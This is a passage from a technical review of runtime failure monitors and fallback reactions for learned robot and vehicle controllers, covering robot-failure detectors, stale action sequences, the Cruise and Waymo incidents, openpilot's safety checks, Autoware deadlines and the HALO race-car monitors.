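Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Both figures use whichever score worked best in each case, so a user who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. On average, the best alarm times came before a successful run would have ended. When the researchers crumpled the towel or changed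 its colour, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged most of the successful runs too.

### Monitors from October 2026

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the policy's internal values to estimate how much of the task remains. The estimate is a weighted sum of these values, and they fit the weights only to successful runs. Suppose a successful run takes 20 s on average. After 10 s, 50% of the task should remain, but the estimate is 80%. The robot is 30 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

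They compared several monitors on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Failed runs detected by halfway | Failed runs detected by the end | Average alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 19% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, without memory | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, a large vision-language model trained further on these tasks | 34% | 72% | 56% |

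Every monitor missed most failures in the first half of a run, although some of those runs had probably not yet gone wrong. By the end, each missed about a quarter to a third. Progress Probes needs no failed runs and takes 0.03 ms, compared with 550 ms for Robometer. Sentinel's consistency test did no better than guessing here. Sentinel's 97% result came from a different type of policy and included the vision-language model.

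The results on a real robot arm are less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.78 for their monitor, Progress Probes, and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But averaging the scores they list for the six tasks gives 0.72 for Progress Probes and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. Progress Probes scored only 0.26 when the robot poured coffee beans. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the policy's internal values.

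All these methods look for signs that something is already going wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the effects of the proposed actions, as a controller simulates a car's path, but it uses a learned model instead of a physics model.

1. A detector network, separate from the policy, turns the camera images into a list of numbers and calculates the present risk of failure.
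2. A predictor network takes information from the detector and the proposed actions, and estimates what the list of numbers will be after the robot has carried them out.
3. The last stage of the detector converts this estimate into a future risk.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold.

In tests on ten simulated household tasks, the monitor was used with two policies, OpenVLA and π₀. At one threshold setting, it detected 62 of 75 OpenVLA failures and raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. For π₀, it detected 51 of 60 failures, with 3 false alarms in 90 runs. A monitor can therefore need much more tuning for one policy than for another.

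On average, alarms came 8% of the run before the failure began for OpenVLA and 4.5% before for π₀, or about 43 and 24 steps in runs of 535 time steps. These averages exclude missed failures, and a vision-language model estimated when each failure began. In the same comparison, SAFE without memory raised its alarms slightly after the failure began.

The prediction uses the proposed actions. When the researchers swapped in actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. With π₀, the accuracy was about 83% whether the network predicted one step or thirty. On tasks that the monitor hadn't seen in training, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68%, about the same as the best older methods.

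On a real two-armed robot, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The alarms didn't stop the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures an intervention would have prevented.

### When the next actions arrive late

A large policy may take longer to compute a sequence of actions than the robot takes to carry it out. If the robot waits for each new sequence, it pauses between sequences. It can avoid this by carrying out the old actions while the policy computes new ones. But as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, the system must then determine when new observations should replace the earlier sequence.

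Suppose a robot arm carries out 20 actions a second and the policy sends them in sequences of 16. After 8 actions, the controller sends a new image to the policy and continues with the other 8, which last 0.4 s. If the new sequence takes 0.6 s to arrive, the controller has no actions for the last 0.2 s of the wait.

When a sequence runs out, repeating the last action holds the arm still if the actions are positions, but keeps it moving if they are speeds. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 10 cm in 0.2 s. A safer controller keeps a short braking movement ready for the end of every sequence, like the car's stored stop.

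The controller must also check the late sequence when it arrives. The policy computed it from the arm's position in an image captured 0.6 s earlier, so its first 12 actions are out of date. If the controller starts with action 1, the arm may jump backwards. If it skips to action 13, only 4 actions remain, and the arm will run out again after 0.2 s. Action 13 may also not match the arm's position, because the arm has been standing still since the old actions ran out. The controller should therefore use the image's capture time to discard expired actions, then test whether the next one is close to the arm's actual position.

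A 5 s plan makes a car less likely to run out of actions, but the plan becomes dangerous long before it ends. At 25 m/s, a 2 s old plan doesn't account for anything that has appeared in the last 50 m of travel. The controller should begin the stored stop when the plan reaches its age limit, even if several points remain.

Some monitors can cause the delay. Liu and colleagues found that one policy took 67 ms to compute a sequence, and 224 ms when Sentinel's consistency test also had to draw 32 samples. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 s per step with 256 samples from a different policy. If the arm in the example had to wait for that result, it would run out of actions every time.

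### A checker that relies on the same picture of the world

A simple checker may be easy to verify and still accept a fatal plan if it gets its distances from the same object list as the policy. Suppose the camera network reports that the stationary flatbed trailer is 60 m away when it is actually 25 m away. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s needs 59.6 m to stop, so the checker accepts a plan that holds that speed. A barrier function would use the same 60 m, so its proof would be correct but based on the wrong distance.

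The robot monitors have a similar weakness. SAFE and Progress Probes use the policy's internal values, so they may miss a change that those values don't reflect. ReAP has its own networks but uses the same cameras as the policy, so neither can detect an object hidden from view.

The usual reply is that a checker can use separate, simpler sensing because it needs less information. A policy has to identify objects, predict where they are going and plan how to pass them, while the stopping test needs only the clear distance ahead, the car's speed and its braking ability. Wheel sensors can measure the speed, and a separate lidar can measure the distance, as in *Perception Simplex*. Several other tests, such as whether the car can drive the path at all, don't need information about obstacles.

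Separate sensing helps only if it has enough range. When the trailer is 25 m away, a lidar shows that the plan is unsafe, but the car can no longer stop. The lidar has to detect the trailer at about 60 m. If the camera network makes the same proportional error at that distance, it reports a seemingly safe 144 m.

The narrower question also leads to false alarms, for example when the lidar detects an object beside the road on a bend. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces these alarms by taking the lane boundaries from the learned model, but its checker then depends partly on the model it checks.

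The reply is therefore convincing for stationary obstacles in the car's path, because measuring the distance to them is enough to reject a bad plan. It is much weaker when safety depends on what someone will do next. A lidar can measure the distance to a pedestrian at the kerb, but it can't show whether she is about to cross. A checker that assumes she will cross must slow the car for every pedestrian at the kerb, and one that relies on a learned prediction can make the same mistake as the policy.

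## What should the consumer do when a check fails?

A failed check prevents harm only if some component acts on it in time. The possible reactions range from discarding one message to stopping the car. Each works only for a limited time or under certain conditions, so most systems need several in sequence. The table applies them to the motorway car when the camera network's distance estimate for the vehicle ahead fails a check.

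| Reaction | How long it stays safe | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the message | Until the next one, 50 ms later | A recent good value and a count of discarded messages |
| Hold the last value | A few tenths of a second, or less if the gap is changing | A quantity that changes slowly |
| Extrapolate | About half a second in close traffic | A correct closing speed at the start |
| Substitute a safe value | Indefinitely, if such a value exists | A value that is harmless in every situation, which a distance doesn't have |
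| Reduce speed or function | For the rest of the trip, if the remaining sensors suffice | Good data for the reduced task |
| Switch to another producer | As long as the backup works | A running backup that doesn't share the fault |
| Hand over to a person | As long as the person can drive | Someone ready to drive, and a system that keeps driving until they do |
| Stop | Until the stopped car endangers someone | Brakes, steering and a suitable place |

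### Extrapolating from the last good image

A controller that extrapolates assumes both vehicles keep their last known speeds. Suppose the vehicle ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the camera takes its last good image. After *t* seconds, the extrapolated distance is too long by ½ × 6 × *t*². The last column shows the error if the car was already closing at 5 m/s and the controller holds the old distance.

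| Time since the last good image | Error in extrapolated distance | Error in closing speed | Error in held distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 s | 0.24 m | 1.7 m/s | 1.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 3 m/s | 3.25 m |
| 1 s | 3 m | 6 m/s | 8 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 12 m/s | 22 m |

After one second, the error in speed is more dangerous than the 3 m error in position, because the vehicle ahead has already slowed to 19 m/s. If the car was following 25 m behind, it has used up the one-second budget calculated earlier and must already be braking fully.

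A more cautious controller assumes that the vehicle ahead began braking hard right after the last image. It then estimates the gap as 25 − 3*t*² metres, which is too long only if the other driver brakes harder than 6 m/s². But the car then slows down slightly in every dropout, usually unnecessarily.

Both methods need an age limit, and the first new value has to pass the normal checks. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers skipped those checks for the value that ended the 1.2 s hold.

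### Confirming a failure before a strong reaction

The residual test described earlier rejects one good distance in a hundred, or one every 5 s on average. If the car brakes only after three rejections in a row, and the false rejections are independent, it brakes needlessly about once every 14 hours. Waiting for the third rejection delays braking by 100 ms.

A fault that spoils every second message never causes three rejections in a row. A consumer that responds to any three rejections among the last five messages catches this fault 200 ms after the first bad message and has a false alarm roughly every two hours.

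The controller should wait for confirmation only before a strong reaction such as braking. It can stop using a suspicious distance at once, because ignoring one good message does little harm. But waiting to brake can also be dangerous. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software suppressed hard braking for a full second, which was nearly all the time left before impact.

*Transition to Safe State based on Age/Integrity of Critical Messages* (Myers and Pelly, 2020), a patent application from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a two-stage response. If important data are too old or haven't arrived within a set time, the vehicle takes a mild step, such as slowing down or cutting less important network traffic. After a second, longer period, it comes to a safe stop. The limits can depend on the type of data, how often the source publishes it, the vehicle's speed and the objects nearby.

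A patent application doesn't show that Zoox uses the design. Myers and Pelly also measure a message's age from the time it was published, so a new message based on a frozen image would pass the age check.

### A reaction, a deadline and a responsible component

ROS 2 can report a missed deadline, but the report has no effect unless a developer has written code that responds to it. Engineers should therefore specify the reaction to each failed check, the latest time it may start and the component that carries it out. Without a time limit, a correct reaction may come too late, and without a named component, each team may assume that another team's software will act.

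A specification for the motorway car could include these entries, with assumed times.

| What fails | Reaction | Latest start | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distance fails the residual test | Discard it and extrapolate | Next control cycle | Speed controller |
| The newest image is over 270 ms old | Release the accelerator and assume the vehicle ahead is braking | 280 ms after that image | Speed controller |
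| Neither the camera nor a backup gives a usable distance | Begin the stored stop | 600 ms after the last good image | Supervisor |
| The supervisor falls silent | Begin the stored stop | 100 ms after its last heartbeat | Brake controller |

If the brakes take 300 ms to build up pressure, the stop in the third row takes full effect 0.9 s after the last good image. That is just inside the one-second budget for following at 25 m.

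Several consumers of one message can each react sensibly and still cause a crash when their reactions combine. Suppose the speed controller brakes at 6 m/s² while the planner swerves with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². Tyres that provide about 8 m/s² can handle either manoeuvre alone, but both together need √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s², so the car slides.

One remedy is a supervisor that collects the results of all the checks and chooses one reaction for the whole car. Until it decides, each consumer may take only steps that can't conflict, such as discarding a value or releasing the accelerator. Engineers have to rank competing reactions in advance, because the rule "choose the most cautious reaction" isn't enough. For example, whether stopping in the lane or pulling over is safer depends on the situation.

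### Latching, and trusting a producer again

If the camera network fails for a second, recovers for two seconds and fails again, a car that reacts to each change will keep braking and accelerating. Latching prevents this. Once the system confirms a failure, it treats the producer as failed, even if good messages return, until a separate condition clears the latch.

Latching can work with graded fallbacks. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, defined a degraded state as the presence of "one or more latched failures" and had five such states, according to investigation documents it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

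| State | Condition | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over, parks and waits for staff |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the secondary system to slow gradually and steer out of high-risk places such as junctions |
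| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A latch needs a careful rule for release. The simplest rule is to release it after a run of good messages, and the length of that run matters. Suppose a healthy camera network passes 99% of checks and one with an intermittent fault passes 90%, with each check independent of the others.

| Good messages required in a row | Average wait for the healthy network | Average wait for the faulty network |
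|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 s | 3.6 s |
| 100 | 8.7 s | 5.2 hours |

With the shorter run, the system soon starts using the faulty network again. The longer run prevents that for hours but delays the healthy network's return by almost 9 s, so the car needs a fallback that is safe for that long.

After a restart, the controller should also check that the images are new and that the restarted program has the right version and settings. A tracker needs several images before its speed estimates are usable. The new values should agree with the backup, and the controller should blend them in gradually, because a sudden change of 0.3 m in the lane position would jerk the steering. If the producer fails again soon after two restarts, the system can keep it switched off until a technician examines it.

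A restart clears a deadlock or corrupted memory, but it doesn't help when the network mistakes a trailer for open road, because the restarted network will compute the same wrong distance from the same image.

### Keeping control after a computer fails

Cutting the power often makes a factory machine safe, but a car at 25 m/s needs 4.2 s and 52 m to stop even when it brakes hard. If the car has no lane position during the stop and its heading is off by 1°, it drifts 0.9 m, the whole margin to the lane marking in an earlier example. A gentler stop at 2 m/s² takes 156 m, and the car would drift 2.7 m.

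*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping immediately can also be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person.

A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, explains that an automated vehicle must keep working until a driver takes over or the vehicle reaches a safe state. Road vehicles can usually reach a safe state faster than aircraft, so Schorn requires them to tolerate only a single fault.

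Handing control to a person takes longer than the earlier examples allow. According to research cited in Cruise's documents, attentive drivers respond to an expected hazard in 1.1 to 1.6 s on average, and to an unexpected one at night in about 2 to 3 s. A car moving at 25 m/s travels 75 m in 3 s. A person who isn't watching the road will need longer to respond.

Switching to a backup can be much faster if the backup is already running. On the motorway car, a second camera computer could publish its own distances continuously. With a 170 ms timeout and a 10 ms control cycle, the controller would switch within 180 ms, in which time the car travels 4.5 m. This requires a complete extra computer whose output goes unused on most trips.

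*On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025) describes a design meant to avoid part of this cost. Aircraft often use three computers and accept the result that at least two agree on. Stoffel's design normally runs only two computers.

1. Two computers run the driving software, and comparison programs called voters check whether hashes of their outputs match. A hash is a short number computed from the data.
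2. If the hashes differ, one computer is faulty, but the voters can't yet tell which.
3. The system starts the software on a third, general-purpose computer and repeats the calculation with stored inputs.
4. The third result identifies the faulty computer, and the third computer takes its place.

On a test bench and in a heavy long-haul truck, the whole process took at most 3.2 s. Stoffel calls this promising, but a vehicle at 25 m/s covers 80 m in that time. In the earlier example with a 25 m gap and a frozen distance reading, the car hits the vehicle ahead after 2.9 s. So the car would have to start slowing down as soon as the hashes differ, then use the third computer to restore full function.

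Schorn also injected faults into a laboratory system built from existing vehicle computers, and judged the measured switching time acceptable for real use. Like the paired processors described earlier, such designs protect against broken hardware but not against errors made by a neural network that all the computers share.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In the automotive field, the state a fallback ends in is called a minimal risk condition, and it is usually a stopped vehicle. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates its safety, because the condition is stable but the remaining risk may not be minimal. He gives the example of a collision in which the manoeuvre to reach that condition caused much of the harm.

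On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car then behaved as it did. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane |
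| −0.78 s | She landed in the Cruise car's lane when the car was still 6.6 m from the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The car sent braking and steering commands because it detected an occupied space |
| 0 s | It hit her at 18.6 mph and recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It came to a stop after running over her |
| 1.83 s | It started moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a degraded state and a stop |
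| 8.8 s | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph |

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software either pulled the car over or kept it where it was.

The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidars, which could detect only her raised leg, to one side, so the software classified the Collision as a side impact. Exponent concluded that this classification was the root cause, because it led to a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should have ended immediately, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the car kept looking for a better position. Cruise said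 its internal analysis was consistent with these findings.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback consumed tracking and map data and acted on both without a check strong enough to catch their errors. The car had other evidence, since it had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, lost her and then hit something. A side camera showed her legs throughout the pull-over, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

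The wheel-speed check eventually ended the manoeuvre, although it could not identify a person. It triggered 4 s after the pull-over began, and the car took another 3 s to stop. Without the check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait for remote help and shouldn't move until it has located every pedestrian, including any under the car. He suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

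His argument is convincing for this case because the car had already stopped. Waiting would have briefly blocked a lane, while moving risked an irreversible injury. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the update.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person works less well when many vehicles need one at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless Waymo taxis that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

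According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

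Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, but invented figures show how quickly such a queue can grow. If 40 people each need 30 s per request, they can answer 80 a minute. At 110 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 7.5 minutes.

A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

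Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the power cut by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but a person will check fewer crossings.

After hitting a pedestrian, a car can ask staff for help, because such collisions are rare enough that these requests seldom create a queue, and the wrong movement can be fatal. Dark traffic signals are much more common and can affect hundreds of cars at once, so each car needs a safe way to handle them alone. Any request for help also needs a timeout and a fallback for when nobody answers, such as moving clear of the junction if the path is free. If requests pile up, staff should answer a car that has just hit something before the cars waiting at dark signals.

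## How do working vehicles combine these checks?

A real vehicle runs several checks at once and needs a way to act on their results. Engineers have documented this for openpilot, which assists drivers of ordinary cars; for Autoware; and for HALO, the safety software of the driverless race car. When a check fails, openpilot hands control to a driver who should already be watching the road, while the race car has to find other data or stop by itself.

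### openpilot's tests on each message

In openpilot, comma.ai's open-source software, a neural network reads images from a device on the windscreen and outputs a path, the lane lines, the vehicle ahead and an estimate of the car's own speed. Other programs turn these outputs into steering and acceleration commands.

The programs receive each other's messages through shared code, which applies three tests. *Source code for cereal.messaging* shows these tests as they stood in April 2024 or earlier.

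The first test is a timeout. Each kind of message has an expected rate, and the receiver treats the producer as alive if the last message arrived within ten expected periods. At 20 messages a second that is 0.5 s, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 12.5 m. The 170 ms timeout worked out earlier for the motorway car is about a third as long. By default, the receiver waits at most 100 ms for new messages and runs the test even if none arrive, so it also detects complete silence. It treats a producer as dead until its first message arrives.

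The second test compares the average message rate with the expected rate. The receiver averages the rate over about the last 10 s and over the last second, and the test passes if either average is within the limits. For a receiver that runs 100 times a second and a producer that should send 20 messages a second, the limits are 16 and 24 messages a second.

A comment in the code describes this test as "slow to fall, quick to recover". If the producer slows to 15 messages a second, the long average takes about 10 s to drop below 16. Once the producer returns to full speed, the short average passes again after about 0.3 s. The slow fall avoids false alarms from brief delays, but the quick recovery puts an unreliable producer back into use sooner than the latch described earlier would.

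The third test checks a flag that the producer sets to mark its data as valid. The flag is "false" by default, so if a programmer forgets to set it, the system raises an alarm rather than missing a fault.

Developers can exempt particular messages from any of these tests. In simulation, the code skips the first two tests for every message, so a simulated drive can't show how often those two would raise false alarms on the road.

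Each message also contains the time its producer created it, but none of the three tests uses it. If the camera software kept delivering the same image, the network could send a valid result 20 times a second and pass all three tests.

### From a failed test to the driver

A failed test raises an event, and the type of event determines the reaction. Other parts of openpilot raise events too.

| What openpilot detects | Reaction |
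|---|---|
| Messages between programs stop or come too slowly | Soft disable |
| The network skips more than 20% of the camera images | Soft disable |
| The network is very uncertain about the car's own speed | Soft disable |
| The car is faster than most cars in the training data | Warning |
| Data from the car's internal network stop | Immediate disable |
| openpilot and its safety microcontroller disagree about whether openpilot may control the car | Immediate disable |

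In a soft disable, openpilot displays an alert to take control and switches itself off after three seconds unless the problem clears. The alert becomes more urgent in the last half second. Most conditions that trigger a soft disable also prevent the driver from switching openpilot on.

Two of the events concern the learned model itself. The speed warning is a simple limit on operating conditions, like the height and speed limits for the landing-pad network. The other, more unusual check compares the network's estimate of the car's speed with the measured speed. Openpilot doesn't need the estimate to determine the car's speed, but a network that gets the speed wrong is probably interpreting the whole scene poorly. The check takes almost no extra computation because the network produces the estimate anyway. It can't reveal a missed trailer if the network estimates the speed correctly.

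A driver can't rely on openpilot's alert alone. Suppose the network stops at the start of a gentle bend and the car keeps its old steering command. With the earlier example's sideways error of 1 m/s² and margin of 0.9 m, correction has to begin within 0.95 s. The timeout takes at least 0.5 s, leaving the driver less than half a second. Attentive drivers in the research Cruise cited needed at least 1.1 s to respond to an expected hazard. To keep the car in its lane, the driver would have to notice the drift before the alert.

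### The panda

A small separate computer, which comma.ai calls the panda, connects openpilot's device to the car's internal network. Every command to the steering, engine and brakes passes through it. The panda enforces two requirements from *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation: the driver must always be able to retake control at once, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. It has no information about the road and doesn't check whether a path is sensible.

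*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older post by comma.ai, explains how the panda enforces the first. The panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or touches the brake pedal. While it is false, the panda doesn't pass on any control commands from openpilot.

If openpilot's record differs from the panda's, the panda blocks the commands and openpilot immediately hands control back to the driver. In one older release, these mismatches came from errors in the code that adapts openpilot to particular cars. A simple downstream check can therefore itself cause interruptions when it misreads the car's state.

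For the second requirement, the panda limits how strongly openpilot can steer, accelerate and brake. *Safety* refers to two ISO standards for these limits and says that the car takes 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways under maximum steering actuation.

If the sideways acceleration is constant, this corresponds to

2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s².

Tyres that can provide 8 m/s² would move the car 1 m in 0.5 s, so the limit gives the driver almost twice as long. The limit also keeps the car well within its tyres' grip, so the driver can still steer back.

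The steering limit leaves the driver little time to correct a fault. If a faulty network suddenly commands the hardest permitted turn when the wheels are 0.9 m from the lane marking, the car reaches the marking after about 0.85 s. To stay inside it, the driver has to counter-steer equally hard within about 0.6 s. Without correction, the car is 1.5 m off its path after 1.1 s and moving sideways at 2.7 m/s. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel the turn and resist it sooner. The limit restricts how far a wrong command can take the car before the driver responds, but it can't guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

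The same steering angle produces 6.25 times as much sideways acceleration at 25 m/s as at 10 m/s, so a limit on the angle would have to change with speed. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, comma.ai redesigned this part of the safety code for Tesla cars so that the limits on sideways acceleration and its rate of change are the same at every speed.

The design follows the Simplex idea of using a small trusted component to check an untrusted one. comma.ai lets other developers replace the neural network freely, but anyone who changes the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them all. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that none of openpilot's functional safety relies on the network. This claim depends on another principle in the post, that with a supervising driver "doing nothing is always a safe option".

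I think the claim is right about the two hazards that the panda controls and misleading about the rest. If the network misses the stationary flatbed trailer, it holds the car's speed. The three message tests pass, the panda detects no excessive command, and the car crashes unless the driver brakes. comma.ai relies on a camera that watches the driver and gives an alert when it detects distraction, but *Safety* calls driver alertness necessary but not sufficient.

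On supported Teslas, the car's own automatic emergency braking also stays active, according to the notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*. This braking is a useful second check if openpilot misses a trailer, because it doesn't depend on openpilot's network.

### Autoware's path deadlines

openpilot's timeout covers one link between two programs. In a longer chain, every program can be slightly slow without exceeding its own limit, and the command still reaches the brakes too late. TIER IV's *Design Overview*, from a Japanese company that develops Autoware, describes a monitor for the whole chain. The page carries a note that the design "has not been implemented yet".

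The design sets a deadline for each path, a series of programs that pass data along. Delay on the path from the sensors through perception, planning and control to the vehicle determines how far the car travels before it begins to brake. Delay on a shorter path, from the sensors to the position estimate, affects how accurately the car locates itself.

Suppose a path on the motorway car starts with a new image every 50 ms and has a deadline of 150 ms. The check would work as follows.

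1. The first program writes its scheduled start time, say 0 ms, into its message.
2. Every later program copies that time unchanged into its own output.
3. The monitor receives the final message, reads the start time and adds one period, so the next run should start at 50 ms.
4. It adds the deadline, which gives 200 ms.
5. If the result of that run hasn't arrived by 200 ms, the monitor publishes a report of a missed deadline.

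The monitor needs nothing from the failed run, because it calculates the deadline from the previous one. It can also detect the steady delay that an ordinary timeout doesn't catch, because each late run misses its deadline.

TIER IV considered a simpler version that would calculate every start time from the first one, but rejected it because small errors in the period add up. If the true period were 50.01 ms, the calculated start times would be off by 0.72 s after an hour.

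A developer who wants an earlier warning can define several overlapping paths. One might end after perception and another after planning, so that a slow detector triggers an alarm before the delay reaches the end of the chain. The report of a missed deadline goes only to Autoware's diagnostic system, and a separate component, the emergency handler, chooses the reaction.

Existing timestamps may not be suitable for this check, because some programs pass them on and others overwrite them. Engineers would have to read the specification of every program on the path or add a new field to the messages. The first run is also a problem because it has no earlier start time from which to calculate its deadline. TIER IV also published a version of the design that assigns the check to a different monitor and lists the choice of clock for Autoware as an open question.

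The deadlines stay fixed while the vehicle drives, so each must be short enough for the most demanding conditions the vehicle may face. A deadline of 150 ms allows 3.75 m of travel at 25 m/s but only 0.75 m at 5 m/s. In slow traffic, the monitor would therefore report harmless delays.

These tests check only timing, so they work the same way for a hand-written planner and a learned one. A learned planner that publishes a path into the trailer within 150 ms would meet its deadline. Rejecting that path requires a test of its content, such as the stopping test described earlier, and this design has no such tests.

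Harder and colleagues write that Autoware's safety features monitor only computing resources, not the health of code or data. They base this on documentation from 2021, so it may not apply to Autoware today.

### HALO's failure analysis

Before building HALO, Harder and colleagues listed the inputs and outputs of each program in the race car and estimated how often each type of fault occurred and how much harm it could do.

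| Type of fault | Example | How often | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node health | A program crashes or hangs | At most about once a season | Critical: a crash is likely without immediate action |
| Data health | A position is inaccurate or late | At least once a week | Marginal: less safety, but no immediate danger |
| Behavioural safety | The car merges too close to an opponent | Every time the car is on the track | Critical |

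The most frequent type is therefore also one of the two most dangerous. For example, the perception software might miss the opponent every few seconds during an overtake.

The engineers couldn't rely on voting between sensors because the car had too few of most kinds to form a majority, and the race rules forbade adding hardware. They also avoided learned monitors because these can't provide guarantees.

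### What HALO's monitors do

HALO consists of four monitors. One, Graceful Stop, checks important data and slows the car gradually when a check fails. Locking the brakes at racing speed could make the car spin, so the engineers treat an emergency stop as a last resort.

| Data | Limit before the car stops | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Race flags sent by radio | 25 s without an update | 1,000 m |
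| Heartbeat from the team's base station | 10 s without an update | 400 m |
| Satellite position | 0.5 s without an update | 20 m |
| Reported standard deviation of the satellite position | 35 cm | |
| Diagnostic report from the low-level hardware | Any reported fault | |

The first two limits are long because parts of the track have poor radio coverage, and a shorter timeout would stop the car on every lap. The engineers based the 0.5 s satellite limit on how far they were willing to let the car drive without a new position, which they calculated as 20 m at a typical racing speed of 40 m/s. At its top speed of 175 mph (78 m/s), the car travels 39 m in that time, so a limit on distance instead of time would be safer.

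Once a stop has begun, a latch prevents the car from speeding up again until 5 s have passed without a stop request.

The Node Health Monitor receives heartbeats from six programs. Its reaction depends on which one has failed, because some of them are needed to stop the car.

| What has failed | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Steering program | Ask Graceful Stop to stop the car |
| Graceful Stop | Send a target speed of zero to the speed controller |
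| Speed controller | Send a moderate braking command directly to the actuator interface |
| Actuator interface | None available; the team or race officials must shut off the engine by radio |
| Program that selects the position source | Take over its work and pass on satellite positions |
| Lidar | Inform the team, which decides whether the car may continue |

Each step bypasses the component that has failed. In the first row, however, the program that crashed is the one that would steer the car along the track while it stops. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 5 s and 100 m to stop from 40 m/s.

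The Node Health Monitor sends its own heartbeat to Graceful Stop, so the two monitors watch each other. The drive-by-wire hardware also checks for a heartbeat and shuts off the engine if the heartbeat stops. Harder and colleagues still list HALO's assumption that its monitors work correctly as a limitation.

A third monitor, the Topic Multiplexer, selects the position source. It returns to the faster filter only after several estimates in a row have low enough covariance.

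The fourth monitor enforces race rules. For example, it sets the target speed when race officials change the flag. It does this only once per change because repeatedly sending the racing speed could overwrite another monitor's order to stop. The engineers solved this small case of conflicting reactions without a central supervisor.

The driving programs also have their own limits. The steering range shrinks from 24° either way below 35 mph to 10° above 100 mph. The program reduces any larger command to the maximum, so a faulty command of 400° would make the car turn as hard as the limit allows. Between 100 and 175 mph the limit stays at 10°, although the same angle produces about three times as much sideways acceleration at the higher speed. The redesigned openpilot limit avoids this.

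The data check outlined in the paper rejects values outside the limits instead of accepting only those inside them, so it has the NaN weakness described earlier. The real code may differ.

### Three faults from the race track

The engineers recorded data during runs at Indianapolis and Las Vegas and present one example of each type of fault.

In the first, the filter's position estimate became less certain. The covariance rose to 0.12385, just above the threshold of 0.1225, while that of the satellite position was 0.000069. These figures correspond to standard deviations of about 35 cm and 0.8 cm. HALO switched to the satellite position, and the car kept driving. (The paper calls the threshold the square root of 35 cm, but it is the square of 0.35 m.)

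In the second, the program that selects the position source crashed. The Node Health Monitor waited 500 ms in case a heartbeat was only late, then supplied satellite positions itself. When the program that provided those positions also crashed, the monitor ordered a stop. During the 500 ms wait, a car at 40 m/s travels 20 m without a new position.

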